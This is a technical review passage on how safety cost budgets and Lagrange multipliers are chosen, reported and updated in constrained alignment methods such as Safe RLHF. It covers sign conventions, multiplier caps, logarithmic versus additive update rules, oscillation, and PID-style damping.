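The useful range of budgets also depends on the method. Choosing among 20 responses can't produce a cost below the lowest of the 20, whereas training can make low-cost responses more likely. The Safe RLHF policy may therefore have been able to meet a budget of −5, and −4 may have been a milder limit for that policy than for the selection method.

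Setting the budget relative to a starting cost has another advantage, which Chittepu and colleagues don't discuss: it works even if the cost scale has no anchored zero. Adding a constant to every score moves the starting cost and the budget together, so the distance between them doesn't change. For Llama, the budget of −4 is half a point below the average cost of choosing by reward alone. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators judge the costlier of two responses half a point apart to be more harmful about 62% of the time. By this measure, the budget required a modest improvement.

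Reading a budget this way requires knowing the starting cost. Chittepu and colleagues describe the fine-tuned Llama model's cost as low, but they don't give a figure for either model when they explain their choice. The −3.50 is the average for the highest-reward response out of 20, which can differ from the average for a single response.

It's also unclear whether the paper's cost scale has an anchored zero. The paper describes a standard Bradley-Terry objective, which uses only comparisons, but the work builds on the Safe RLHF code, and BeaverTails includes the safety labels needed for anchoring. The paper doesn't state whether Llama and Qwen shared a cost model. If each had its own, and neither had an anchored zero, part of the 4.8-point difference between the two budgets could come from a difference in where the zeros fell.

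Under this approach, a model that starts out more harmful gets a looser limit, which is a weakness in a safety standard. If the zero is anchored, a response at Qwen's budget of 0.8 has a 69% chance of an unsafe label. A budget set this way is acceptable for testing an algorithm, because the experiment needs a constraint that has some effect. But a developer deciding whether two models are safe enough to release would want to hold both to the same limit.

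### A number chosen after seeing the results

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* compares budgets of 1.4, 1.495, 1.5 and 1.6, and uses 1.495 because it gave a good trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness.

Trying several budgets is reasonable, and reporting all of them is better than reporting only the best one. But the researchers scored all four budgets on a test set that they also used for their main comparison with other methods. If they chose 1.495 from these scores, that budget's result on the test set probably looks somewhat better than it should. The paper's other test set, TruthfulQA, contains questions that people often answer with common misconceptions. It gives a less biased comparison if the researchers didn't use it to choose the budget.

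A budget chosen in this way also depends on the rest of the training run. The researchers started from a policy they had already trained with a fixed multiplier of 2, then ran only 20 training steps with an adaptive multiplier. Such a short run may end before the multiplier and the cost have settled. A different starting policy or a longer run could make some other budget look best, so another team couldn't simply reuse 1.495.

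### Did the trained models meet their budgets?

To check whether training met its budget, a reader needs the final average cost on the cost model that the budget refers to. The table shows what each paper reports. A multiplier trace is a graph of the multiplier during training.

| Run | Other budgets tried | Average cost on the budget's own scale | Multiplier trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues, round 1 | No | As a curve during training | Yes |
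| Rounds 2 and 3 | No | No | No |
| Chittepu and colleagues, selection among 20 responses | Eight for Llama | Yes | Not applicable |
| Their Safe RLHF policies | No | No | No |
| *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* | Four | No | Yes |

None of the three papers shows results from repeated training runs with different random seeds.

Chittepu and colleagues set their multiplier using a method that aims for a slightly lower cost than the stated budget. They estimated the multiplier from 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each, repeated the estimate on 10,000 random resamples of these data, and used a value near the top of the resulting range. This guards against prompts in use being harder than those used for calibration. As expected, Llama's average cost was slightly under budget, at −4.13 with a budget of −4.

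This resampling measures only the uncertainty from the calibration data. It doesn't show how much the results would vary if the team retrained the cost model, or retrained the Safe RLHF policy from a different random seed. The paper scores the trained policies with the unified Beaver models, so those scores don't show whether the Safe RLHF policies met budgets of −4 and 0.8 on the cost model used in training.

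Dai and colleagues published a curve for only the first round of the original Safe RLHF runs, when the budget was zero. They show none for the two rounds with a budget of −3, so their paper doesn't establish that the average cost ever reached −3. Beaver-v3's low rate of harmful responses doesn't establish this, because policies with very different average costs can have the same rate. The scatter plots of individual responses are not enough evidence either, because they use the unified cost model, which differs from the cost models used in training.

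The multiplier trace in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* is more informative. The multiplier rises while the policy is over budget, then falls once the cost drops below the limit. This suggests that the policy met the budget at some point during training, at least on the recent responses used for the update. However, the final test scores come from the first-round Beaver cost model, while the budget refers to the unified one. The policy trained with a budget of 1.495 had an average cost of about 3.05 on the first-round model, but the two figures are on different scales.

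The same paper describes the adaptive version as performing significantly better than the version with a fixed multiplier of 2, but in its tables the adaptive version appears to do worse than a version with a fixed multiplier of 3. In the table that compares budgets, the adaptive version with a budget of 1.495 scores −3.05 for harmlessness and −9.96 for helpfulness, where higher is better for both. In another table, with the same test set and scoring models, the version with a fixed multiplier of 3 scores 10.60 and 0.14. The tables may use different generation settings or sign conventions, or one may contain an error. Better reporting might have resolved this, but until it is clear, the scores are weak support for choosing a budget of 1.495.

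The budgets of 1.495 and 1.5 are almost identical, but the two runs' average helpfulness scores differ by 5.7 points. Ordinary variation between runs might explain much of this difference. If so, the preference for 1.495 over 1.5 reflects chance more than the budget. Repeated runs would help test this too.

*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* plots a training curve that combines the performance objective and the weighted safety cost in one number. The curve decreases and then levels off, which is evidence that the algorithm stabilizes. Readers can't tell from this curve whether the policy met its safety limit, because the combined number can fall when performance improves, when safety improves, or when the multiplier shrinks while the safety cost is positive.

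### Sign conventions

Papers write the same limit in several ways, and some differences are easy to miss. For example, Dai and colleagues add d to the cost in their equations but list −d in their table of training settings. The table below shows an upper limit of −3 on the average cost in each notation.

| Where the notation appears | Form | A limit of −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Equations in Safe RLHF | E[c] + d ≤ 0 | d = 3 |
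| Settings table in Safe RLHF | threshold = −d | threshold = −3 |
| Chittepu and colleagues | E[c] ≤ τ | τ = −3 |
| Results that use negated cost | harmlessness = −E[c] | harmlessness of at least 3 |

Using the −3 from the Safe RLHF settings table as d in the equation would be a mistake. The constraint would become E[c] − 3 ≤ 0, which allows an average cost of up to +3. This moves the limit six points, from −3, which is well inside the safe range, to +3, which is well inside the unsafe range.

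Negated costs create a similar risk. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* sets its budget as an upper limit on cost, but its results tables report harmlessness, which is cost with the sign reversed. A reader who mistook the harmlessness score of −3.05 for a cost would conclude that the policy was far below its budget of 1.495, when its cost was actually +3.05 and therefore over budget.

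Chittepu and colleagues use "slack" for the expected cost minus the budget, so a negative slack means the policy meets the constraint. In optimisation, slack more often means the room left under a limit, which is positive when a policy complies. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* minimises its main objective and treats performance as a cost, so the sign of helpfulness can also differ between papers.

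### Papers, scripts and unlisted settings

The settings in a published paper don't always match those in the scripts that circulate with it. One public training script for Safe RLHF has a budget of 0, a multiplier learning rate of 0.1 and a maximum multiplier of 5. In the paper, that learning rate is 0.01 for the first round and 0.04 for the other two, and the table of settings has no entry for a maximum.

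| Source of settings | Budget | Multiplier learning rate | Maximum multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues, round 1 | 0 | 0.01 | Not listed |
| Rounds 2 and 3 | −3 | 0.04 | Not listed |
| A public Safe RLHF script | 0 | 0.1 | 5 |
| *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* | 1.495 | 0.5 | 10 |

These differences matter when other researchers use Safe RLHF as a baseline. Chittepu and colleagues trained their baseline with the hyperparameters "reported in" Dai and colleagues' paper, except for the budget. But that paper reports three sets, one for each round, with different learning rates and starting multipliers. It is unclear from the description which set Chittepu and colleagues used, or whether a maximum from the code also applied.

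If the multiplier has a maximum and reaches it while the policy is still over budget, the program can't penalise cost any more heavily, and training may end with the budget unmet. In the Llama sweep by Chittepu and colleagues, a budget of −4.5 needed a multiplier of about 17. On those reward and cost scales, a maximum of 5 or 10 would have kept the selection method from meeting that budget. If a paper reports only the budget, readers can't tell whether a maximum multiplier kept training from meeting it.

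The average cost also depends on settings that papers often mention only in passing. Dai and colleagues trained on responses sampled at a temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely words more common, but they produced the responses in their scatter plots by always choosing the most likely next word. The same policy can have different average costs under these two procedures. During training, the program compares the budget with a moving average of recent costs. Dai and colleagues don't list how many costs this average covers, while *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* lists 128.

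The mix of prompts can matter even more. Suppose a policy's responses have an average cost of −8 on harmless prompts and +2 on dangerous ones. The overall average is −3 if half the prompts are dangerous and 0 if 80% are, even though the policy is the same. Dai and colleagues changed their mix in every round, so their budget of −3 applied to different mixes in the second and third rounds.

### Comparing methods that have different budgets

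A fair comparison between constrained methods should hold them to the same budget. Chittepu and colleagues gave Safe RLHF and their own method the same budget for each language model. Safe RLHF achieved the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness in their Llama evaluation, and a looser budget can't explain that result.

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* compares its own adaptive method, trained with a budget of 1.495, with Beaver-v3, trained with a budget of −3 on a different cost model. Beaver-v3 performed better on the Safe RLHF test set. The researchers attribute this to the usual trade-off between memory and performance, since Safe RLHF trains three models and their method trains two. That may be right, but the two policies also had different safety targets, and no run in the paper separates the two explanations.

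Other methods in the same comparison have no stated budget. PeCAN (2024) uses a fixed multiplier of 3.2. SACPO (2024) fixes the ratio of the KL weight to the multiplier at 0.025, which implies a multiplier of 4 when the KL weight is 0.1. These settings determine how heavily the methods penalise cost but do not specify the final average cost. A reader could recover the matching budget only if the researchers measured and published that average.

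### Have large developers published budgets?

All the budgets in this comparison come from academic research teams, which worked mainly at Peking University, the University of Massachusetts Amherst, the Singapore University of Technology and Design, and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. One member of the Massachusetts team also has a position at Amazon, but according to the paper, the work is not associated with the company.

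None of these papers gives an example of a budget published by a large developer, though one may exist elsewhere. The closest case they mention is Llama 2, Meta's 2023 family of language models, which Dai and colleagues cite as an example of developers adjusting the weights between reward and cost by hand. These weights act as a multiplier but don't set an upper limit on average cost.

### What a paper needs to state

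A reader can interpret a budget only if the paper reports at least the following:

- **The cost model.** The paper should name the exact version, describe its training loss, and state whether safety labels anchor its zero.
- **The constraint.** An inequality such as "average cost ≤ −3" removes any doubt about the sign.
- **The average.** This requires the mix of prompts, the sampling settings and the number of recent responses that the program averages during training.
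- **The starting and final costs.** Both should come from the cost model that the budget refers to, with the same prompts and sampling settings. The share of responses above zero should accompany them, because an average can hide a group of harmful responses.
- **The reason for the number.** If the researchers tried other budgets, they should list them and identify the data they used to choose.
- **The multiplier.** Its starting value, learning rate, maximum and final value show whether the program was still able to enforce the budget when training ended.
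- **The variation between runs.** Without repeated runs, a reader can't tell a small effect of the budget from chance.

Researchers could report most of this in a short paragraph. In a hypothetical example, they limited the average cost to at most −3 on a named cost model with an anchored zero, over a prompt set in which 40% of the prompts were dangerous. The starting model averaged −1.2, the final policy averaged −3.1, and 6% of the final policy's responses scored above zero. The researchers chose −3 over −1 and −5 using separate validation prompts. The multiplier ended at 0.8 with a maximum of 10, and three training runs finished within 0.2 points of one another.

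## How does the multiplier respond when the cost is over or under budget?

The multiplier rises while the average cost is over budget and falls while it is under, but how fast it changes depends on the update rule. Under the simplest rule, a given excess cost changes the multiplier by the same amount regardless of its current value. Under the rule in Safe RLHF, the change depends on the current value, so a small multiplier is slow to rise again and a large one can grow uncontrollably within a few updates.

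### The additive rule

The additive rule is:

λ_new = max(0, λ + α · e)

Each update adds αe to the multiplier, where e is the excess cost and α is the multiplier's learning rate. This rule comes from stepping downhill on the dual function, whose slope is minus the excess cost. Strictly, that slope uses the excess cost of the best policy at the current multiplier, but training programs use the cost of whatever policy they have. With a learning rate of 0.04, a policy 5 points over budget raises the multiplier by 0.2 per update, and a policy 5 points under budget lowers it by 0.2 per update until it reaches zero.

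*Lagrangian Methods*, a guide to the OmniSafe software library for safe reinforcement learning, gives this rule. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses it with an upper limit to train models that take both images and text.

Some programs use the excess cost to update the multiplier through Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradient. In *Lagrangian Methods*, the guide to the safe reinforcement learning library SafePO, the multiplier starts at 0.001 and the learning rate is 0.035. If the excess cost is steady, each Adam step is about as large as the learning rate, so the multiplier takes about 29 updates to reach 1 whether the policy is one point over budget or ten.

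*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) trains agents in environments with built-in costs, rather than training language models. It also uses Adam, and it adds a second term to the excess cost, which is positive when a vision-language model's danger score is above a reference level. The multiplier stops moving when the two terms cancel, rather than when the cost equals the budget. For example, if the second term stays at +2, the multiplier keeps rising until the average cost is two points below the budget.

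### Safe RLHF's logarithmic rule

Dai and colleagues update the logarithm of the multiplier instead:

ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · e

This is the same as multiplying λ by exp(αλe). The extra λ in the exponent comes from the chain rule, because a small change in ln λ changes λ by λ times as much. Working with the logarithm keeps the multiplier from becoming negative, which is a reason *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* gives for using it in its own program.

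When the steps are small, the logarithmic rule changes the multiplier λ by about αλ²e, which is λ² times the additive step. The two rules therefore change λ at the same speed when λ is 1. The logarithmic rule is 100 times slower than the additive one when λ is 0.1, and 25 times faster when λ is 5.

The pattern is easier to see in 1/λ, which falls by about αe at each update. With a constant excess cost, the number of updates needed to go from one multiplier to another is about:

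(1/λ_start − 1/λ_end) / (αe)

With a learning rate of 0.04 and an excess cost of 5, the reciprocal of the multiplier, 1/λ, falls by 0.2 per update. λ therefore takes about 45 updates to rise from 0.1 to 1, as 1/λ falls from 10 to 1, but only about four to rise from 1 to 5, as 1/λ falls from 1 to 0.2.

| Change in multiplier | Excess cost | Additive rule | Logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | +5 | 5 updates | about 45 updates |
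| 1 to 5 | +5 | 20 updates | about 4 updates |
| 5 to 1 | −5 | 20 updates | about 4 updates |
| 1 to 0.1 | −5 | 5 updates | about 45 updates |

The formula treats the updates as continuous. If we apply the rule step by step, the multiplier rises above 5 on the fifth update of the increase and falls below 1 on the third update of the decrease.

The slow recovery matters most after a long period under budget. Suppose the multiplier starts at 1 and the policy stays 5 points under budget for 100 updates. Under the additive rule, the multiplier reaches zero after five updates and stays there. If the policy then goes 5 points over budget, the multiplier returns to 1 in five updates. Under the logarithmic rule, the multiplier falls to about 0.05 over the 100 updates and then needs about 100 updates over budget to return to 1.

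Dai and colleagues write that alternating the two updates ensures that any change in potential harm is "rapidly reflected in the multiplier". Under their rule, this is true only when the multiplier isn't small. If a policy has been comfortably safe for a long time, the multiplier will be small, and the policy could become more harmful for many updates before the penalty grew enough to matter.

### Starting values and learning rates

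Under the logarithmic rule, the starting value affects both the initial penalty and how fast the multiplier first changes. Doubling the multiplier takes about 1/(2λαe) updates, so halving either the starting value or the learning rate doubles this time. The table gives the number of updates needed to at least double the starting multiplier if the policy stays one point over budget, assuming plain gradient steps on ln λ. The script is the public one mentioned earlier, from PKU-Alignment, the Peking University team that developed Safe RLHF.

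| Run | Starting multiplier | Learning rate | Updates to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF, round 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 51 |
| Round 2 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 26 |
| Round 3 | 1 | 0.04 | 13 |
| PKU-Alignment script | 1 | 0.1 | 6 |
| *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The second round had four times the learning rate of the first but started from half the multiplier, so its initial response was only about twice as fast. This comparison covers only the update rules. One point of cost may not mean the same thing in each run, and the number of responses per update also differs.

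The multiplier changes much faster in the last run than in the others. An excess cost of 1.6 would raise it from 2 to its maximum of 10 in one update. From 10, a cost one point under budget would cut it to 0.07 in one update, and the multiplier would then need about 30 updates at one point over budget to return to 2.

The same paper's theoretical algorithm uses the additive rule, with a learning rate that shrinks as the planned number of updates grows. It trains a new policy to completion before each multiplier update. The experiments use the logarithmic rule and update the multiplier during training, so the paper's guarantee doesn't cover their multiplier updates.

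Sources disagree about how much the multiplier's starting value matters. According to OmniSafe's guide, Lagrangian methods are sensitive to both this value and the learning rate. If either is too large, the agent may earn little reward, and if either is too small, the agent may violate the constraint. Ji, Chen and colleagues found little sensitivity when they trained the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-7B from several starting values. With an adaptive multiplier, the model's win rates for helpfulness and safety stayed around 70% in comparisons judged by GPT-4o. With a fixed multiplier, the results depended heavily on the value chosen, and extreme values sometimes produced gibberish.

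These findings can both be right. In the training run that Ji, Chen and colleagues plot, the multiplier quickly climbs to its upper limit. If the other runs did the same, their starting values would have influenced only the first few updates. A small starting value would matter for longer under the logarithmic rule, or in a short run with a low learning rate.

### Why implementations cap the multiplier

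Under the logarithmic rule, a constant excess cost makes the multiplier grow faster and faster. With a starting value of 1, a learning rate of 0.04 and an excess cost of 5, the multiplier is 3.3 after four updates, 6.3 after five, 22 after six and about 1,750 after seven. After the eighth, it would be too large for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Under the additive rule with the same settings, it would be only 2.4 after seven updates.

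In real training, a rising multiplier should bring the cost down before this happens. But the reinforcement learning algorithm limits how far each update can move the policy, and the measured cost is an average over recent responses, so the excess cost can stay high for several updates after the penalty is strong enough.

A runaway multiplier also falls too sharply when the policy comes in under budget. If the multiplier has reached 22 and the policy's cost then drops to 5 points under budget, one update cuts the multiplier to 0.27, which turns a very heavy penalty into a light one. Returning to a multiplier of 1 would then take about 13 updates at 5 points over budget. If the multiplier were capped at 5, one update at 5 points under budget would lower it only from 5 to 1.8.

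The additive rule has less need for a maximum multiplier. OmniSafe's *Lagrange Multiplier* documentation lists the maximum as optional, with none by default, and *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* uses none. Ji, Chen and colleagues did add one, because they found that "naive Lagrange updates can lead to model collapse" in vision-language training. They call it a "Budget Bound", although it limits the multiplier, not the budget. In the main text, they compare their method with other alignment methods and with fixed multipliers, but not with an adaptive multiplier without a maximum, so these results don't show how much of the stability came from the maximum.

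*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* gives a theoretical basis for choosing the maximum. Suppose the developers know of a safe policy whose average cost is m points under budget. Let f_safe be its expected reward less the KL penalty, and let f_best be the highest value that any policy within budget can reach. At the right multiplier λ*, the highest value of the Lagrangian equals f_best. The safe policy can't exceed this value, so f_safe + λ*m ≤ f_best, which gives:

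λ* ≤ (f_best − f_safe) / m

The paper assumes that the developers know a number at least as large as this bound, and sets the maximum to twice that number. In the earlier example with a budget of 0, the refusing policy has a reward of 2 and is 2 points under budget, and the best attainable reward is 6. The bound is therefore (6 − 2)/2 = 2, which equals the optimal multiplier, and doubling it gives a maximum of 4.

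Developers don't know f_best before training, and the researchers tuned the maximum by experiment, setting it to 10. A policy trained without any constraint gives a rougher bound, because no policy within budget can score higher. In the example, the permissive policy's reward of 10 gives (10 − 2)/2 = 4. This calculation requires only two policies, which developers could train or approximate, and the result would be easier to defend than a round number.

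### When a run stays at the cap

While the multiplier stays at its maximum, the run is the same as training with a fixed weight on cost, so the budget no longer influences the policy. For example, two runs with budgets of −3 and −5 apply the same penalty while both multipliers stay at a maximum of 5.

A run can stay at the cap for three reasons:

- The policy is still learning, and the cost will reach the budget if training continues.
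- Some policy could meet the budget, but only with a multiplier above the maximum.
- No policy available to the training method can meet the budget.

The cost curve helps to tell these apart. If the cost is still falling, the run may need more time. If the cost has levelled off above the budget, the developers can raise the multiplier's maximum and continue training. If the cost then falls further, this suggests that the maximum was too low. If it doesn't, the model probably can't meet the budget with that training method, although a policy that has stopped exploring different responses would show the same pattern.

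### How the cost scale changes the speed

If developers multiply every cost and the budget by a factor of *a*, the right multiplier shrinks by the same factor, so a multiplier of λ on the new scale is equivalent to *a*λ on the old one.

If costs and the budget are both multiplied by a, the excess cost is a times larger, so under the additive rule each update changes the multiplier by a times as much. Each unit of the new multiplier also has the same effect as a units of the old one. On the old scale, the multiplier therefore moves as if its learning rate were a² times larger. For example, if a is 2, an excess of 5 becomes 10, and an update at a learning rate of 0.04 adds 0.4 instead of 0.2. That is equivalent to adding 0.8 on the old scale, four times the original step.

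With Adam, the factor is roughly a instead of a², because Adam largely cancels the change in gradient size, but a step of the same size still carries a times as much weight.

The logarithmic rule has neither problem. Its step depends on λ · e, which doesn't change when λ is a times smaller and e is a times larger. This is an advantage when the cost model's unit is arbitrary, but it only holds if the developers also divide the multiplier's starting value and maximum by a. If costs double and the starting multiplier stays at 1, training begins with the equivalent of 2 on the old scale, and the first updates are correspondingly faster. Similarly, a maximum left at 5 becomes the equivalent of 10.

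Reusing a learning rate with a different cost model is risky under the additive rule, because if the new model's scores are spread three times as widely, the multiplier responds nine times as strongly. Under the logarithmic rule, the starting value and the maximum are the settings to check.

### Dividing by 1 + λ

The cost scale also matters in Safe RLHF because Dai and colleagues divide the policy's objective by 1 + λ. The weights on reward and cost then add up to one, so a large multiplier doesn't make the policy's updates larger overall. OmniSafe and SafePO divide by the same quantity. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* trains its policy on reward minus λ times cost without this division, so only the multiplier's maximum limits the size of the cost term.

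In Safe RLHF, the division also changes the relative strength of the KL penalty, which Dai and colleagues split evenly between the reward and the cost. If K is log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), the combined objective before the division is:

(r − (β/2)K) − λ(c + (β/2)K) = r − λc − (1 + λ)(β/2)K

After division by 1 + λ, the objective is (r − λc)/(1 + λ) − (β/2)K, so the KL coefficient relative to r − λc is (1 + λ)β/2. The table uses the paper's value of β, 0.1.

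| Multiplier | Weight on reward | Weight on cost | KL coefficient relative to r − λc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.55 |

The relative coefficient equals the usual β only when the multiplier is 1. When the policy is over budget, the multiplier rises and the penalty also keeps the policy closer to the reference model. When the policy is safely under budget, the multiplier approaches zero and the relative coefficient falls toward half of β, which makes it easier for the policy to exploit errors in the reward model.

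The relative weight of the extra instruction-following loss changes in the same way, because Dai and colleagues don't divide that loss by 1 + λ. Compared with r − λc, it counts six times as much at a multiplier of 5 as at zero. A drop in helpfulness while the multiplier is high could therefore come from the cost penalty, the KL penalty, the instruction data, or a mixture of them.

Dividing by 1 + λ also limits the effect of raising the multiplier. For a fixed multiplier, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp(2(r − λc)/((1 + λ)β)) and rescales them to sum to one. The table assumes β = 1 and two responses with the same reward whose costs differ by one point. It shows how much the penalty shrinks the odds of the higher-cost response compared with the reference model.

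| Multiplier | Textbook Lagrangian | Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | to 37% | to 37% |
| 5 | to 0.7% | to 19% |
| No limit | to 0% | to 14% |

This limit matters far less with the paper's actual β of 0.1, because even a one-point difference in cost could shrink the odds by a factor of several hundred million. But a policy in training never reaches this ideal, and its updates still depend on the relative weights in the objective.

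A higher multiplier can weaken the preference for a safer response if that response is also more helpful. Suppose the safer response has a reward of 3 and a cost of 0, and the other has a reward of 0 and a cost of 1. Under the textbook Lagrangian, the safer response leads by 3 + λ, which grows with the multiplier λ. Safe RLHF divides this lead by 1 + λ, so it falls from 3 at a multiplier of 0 to 2 at a multiplier of 1 and 1.3 at a multiplier of 5, though the safer response still scores higher. This shouldn't matter much on prompts where helpfulness and safety conflict, the kind the method was designed for.

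The two updates also use slightly different costs. The policy learns from a cost that includes half of the KL penalty, while the multiplier depends only on the cost model's output. If the average divergence were 10, that half would amount to 0.5 points of cost. In this version, the theoretical result that raising the multiplier never raises the best policy's cost applies to the cost that includes half of the penalty.

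### What published traces show

A multiplier has settled if it stays close to one value while the average cost stays at the budget, or if it stays at zero while the cost remains under budget. A trace can show either only if it continues for some time after the multiplier's first rise and fall.

| Run | Update rule | Length | Course of the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF, round 1 | Logarithmic | Three passes over the prompts | Smaller when the policy meets the budget |
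| *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* | Logarithmic, capped at 10 | 20 training steps | Rises, then falls |
| *Safe RLHF-V* | Additive, capped | Until cost and reward level off | Rises to the cap, stays there, oscillates, then falls to zero |

The 20-step run is too short to show whether the multiplier settles. It shows that the multiplier changes direction when the cost crosses the budget, as the update rule guarantees. At this run's learning rate, the multiplier could take longer than the whole run to recover from one sharp fall, so its final value is weak evidence of the right weight for a budget of 1.495.

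The first round of Safe RLHF is long enough in principle, and Dai and colleagues plot the moving average of the cost alongside the multiplier. Readers need both curves because a small multiplier can look settled under the logarithmic rule when it isn't. At the first round's multiplier learning rate of 0.01, a multiplier of 0.1 falls only to 0.09 after 100 updates with the cost one point under budget. The policy's learning rate also decreased over the round, so a level cost near the end may partly mean that the policy had almost stopped changing. The second and third rounds would have been a better test because the policy's learning rate was constant, but the paper doesn't plot these curves for them.

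The trace from Ji, Chen and colleagues covers the most stages. The untrained model starts over budget, and the multiplier quickly reaches its maximum and stays there while unsafe responses become less likely. The multiplier then oscillates while the cost stays near the budget. In what the researchers call the final convergence phase, the cost and reward level off and the multiplier declines from its maximum to zero.

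A multiplier that falls from its maximum to zero is still changing, so training may not have settled even if the cost and reward look stable. At zero, the objective no longer penalises cost, and further training could make the policy more harmful again as it optimises for reward. Ji, Chen and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign that the model now meets the constraint. To confirm that it no longer needs the penalty, they would have to continue training at zero and check that the cost stays under budget.

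## Why does the multiplier oscillate, and what does a noisy cost estimate do to it?

The multiplier oscillates because it rises for as long as the policy is over budget, so it peaks just as the cost gets back to the budget. The heavy penalty then pushes the cost well below the budget, and the multiplier falls until the cost exceeds the budget again and the cycle repeats. Separately, noise in the cost estimate makes the multiplier wander and, when the multiplier is near zero, keeps it too high on average.

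### A two-variable model

Let e be the excess cost and let u be the multiplier minus its right value. Close to the right value, a simple approximation is:

change in e per update = −k · u

change in u per update = α · e

The first line is the assumption that the policy's cost falls while the penalty is too heavy and rises while it is too light, at a rate set by k. The second line is the additive rule.

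Suppose α is 0.04, k is 0.25 and the right multiplier is 3. Training starts with the multiplier at 3, but the policy is 5 points over budget.

| Update | Excess cost | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5 | 3 |
| 16 | about 0 | 5 |
| 31 | −5 | 3 |
| 47 | about 0 | 1 |
| 63 | +5 | 3 |

The run returns to its starting point after 63 updates. The multiplier passes through its equilibrium value when the cost is furthest from the budget, and by the time the cost meets the budget, the multiplier is at its furthest from equilibrium. The two equations contain no damping, so the cycle repeats at the same amplitude every 2π/√(αk) updates.

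The logarithmic rule in Safe RLHF behaves the same way near the right multiplier, but with a learning rate of α times the square of that multiplier. In this example the rate is 0.36 instead of 0.04, and the cycle takes about 21 updates.

### Delay and damping

In the table, each multiplier update uses the newest policy's cost. If the cost was measured on an older policy, the multiplier keeps rising after the current policy has come under budget, and each swing is larger than the last. The next table uses the same settings and the additive rule.

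| Age of the cost measurement | Size of each cycle compared with the previous one |
|---|---|
| Current | 1 |
| 1 update | 1.4 times |
| 2 updates | 1.9 times |
| 4 updates | 3.3 times |

The swings can't grow forever, because the multiplier can't go below zero or above its maximum. A run with a long delay would therefore end up alternating between a very light penalty and a very heavy one.

Damping shrinks this cycle. It arises if the policy settles at some cost whenever the multiplier is held fixed, because the first equation then gains a term that pulls the excess cost back. The KL penalty should provide damping in language model training, because it gives the policy a single optimum to settle towards at each fixed multiplier. In practice, the amount of damping depends on the penalty's weight and on how quickly the policy learns.

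Developers can also add damping through the multiplier itself, by adding a term proportional to the current excess cost:

λ = (accumulated part) + K_P · e

The accumulated part still follows the additive rule. The new term is large while the policy is far over budget and shrinks to zero as the cost reaches the budget, so the total penalty starts to fall before the cost drops below it. In the example, a K_P of 0.2 makes each cycle about a fifth the size of the previous one. With a K_P of 0.8, the cost dips about 0.6 points under budget once and then settles without further cycles.

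For short delays, the proportional term outweighs the growth when K_P is greater than α times the delay in updates. But K_P can also be too large. The proportional term passes every error in the cost estimate directly into the multiplier, and a strong reaction to an old measurement can itself start an oscillation.

### PID multipliers

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, introduced this idea to constrained reinforcement learning. They pointed out that the usual multiplier update is what control engineers call integral control, because it adds up past errors. They added the two other standard parts of a PID controller, a proportional term and a derivative term:

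λ = max(0, K_P · e + K_I · I + K_D · d)

Here I is the running sum of excess costs, which cannot go below zero, and d is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell. With K_P and K_D set to zero, the formula reduces to the ordinary method. The derivative term raises the penalty while the cost is rising, even if the policy is still under budget.

Platt and Barr showed in 1988 that the ordinary method behaves like an oscillator whose damping comes from the curvature of the objective and the constraint. Stooke and colleagues extended this result by proving that the proportional term only adds to the damping. They left a full analysis of the combined controller for later work.

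They tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot moves towards goals and incurs a cost when it touches hazards. With the ordinary multiplier, they saw oscillation or overshoot in most of the environments. In one task with a four-legged, 12-jointed robot, they tried four cost limits from 50 to 200. The cost swung above and below the limit in all four cases, and a K_P of 1 damped the swings in each.

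They also varied K_I, the multiplier's learning rate, over several orders of magnitude. Raising it made the oscillations shorter and smaller until they vanished. The two-variable model predicts the shorter, smaller oscillations. If the multiplier starts in the wrong place, quadrupling the learning rate halves both the length of the cycle and the size of the cost swings. But high learning rates reduced reward. At a K_I of 0.1, the multiplier jumped between extremes from one update to the next, and the robot had little chance to learn the task. A moderate K_I with a proportional term kept the cost under control and the reward high. They averaged the results for each setting over four runs, and the advantage appeared in all four environments they compared, as long as K_I was below 0.1.

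Reward and cost models have arbitrary units, and Stooke and colleagues tested how reward scale affects training. They multiplied all rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10. With the ordinary objective, the same controller settings produced very different training runs. When they rescaled the cost gradient at each step to the same length as the reward gradient, the three runs became nearly identical. This rescaling gives a given multiplier about the same weight whatever the units, but the budget still depends on the cost model's units.

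*Saute RL* (2022), by a different team, compared a PID multiplier with an ordinary one on similar simulated tasks and reports no significant difference "even after significant tuning efforts". In a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, the two earned the same average reward. The PID version had a slightly lower average cost (13.7 against 16.7) but a higher cost in its worst 1% of episodes (at least 83 against 64). That run used a K_P of 0.1, weaker than the 0.25 and 1 that Stooke and colleagues used in their main comparisons, although the same value can have a different effect in a different task. Theory and individual training curves both give strong evidence that a proportional term can damp oscillation, but whether it improves the final policy seems to depend on the task and the tuning.

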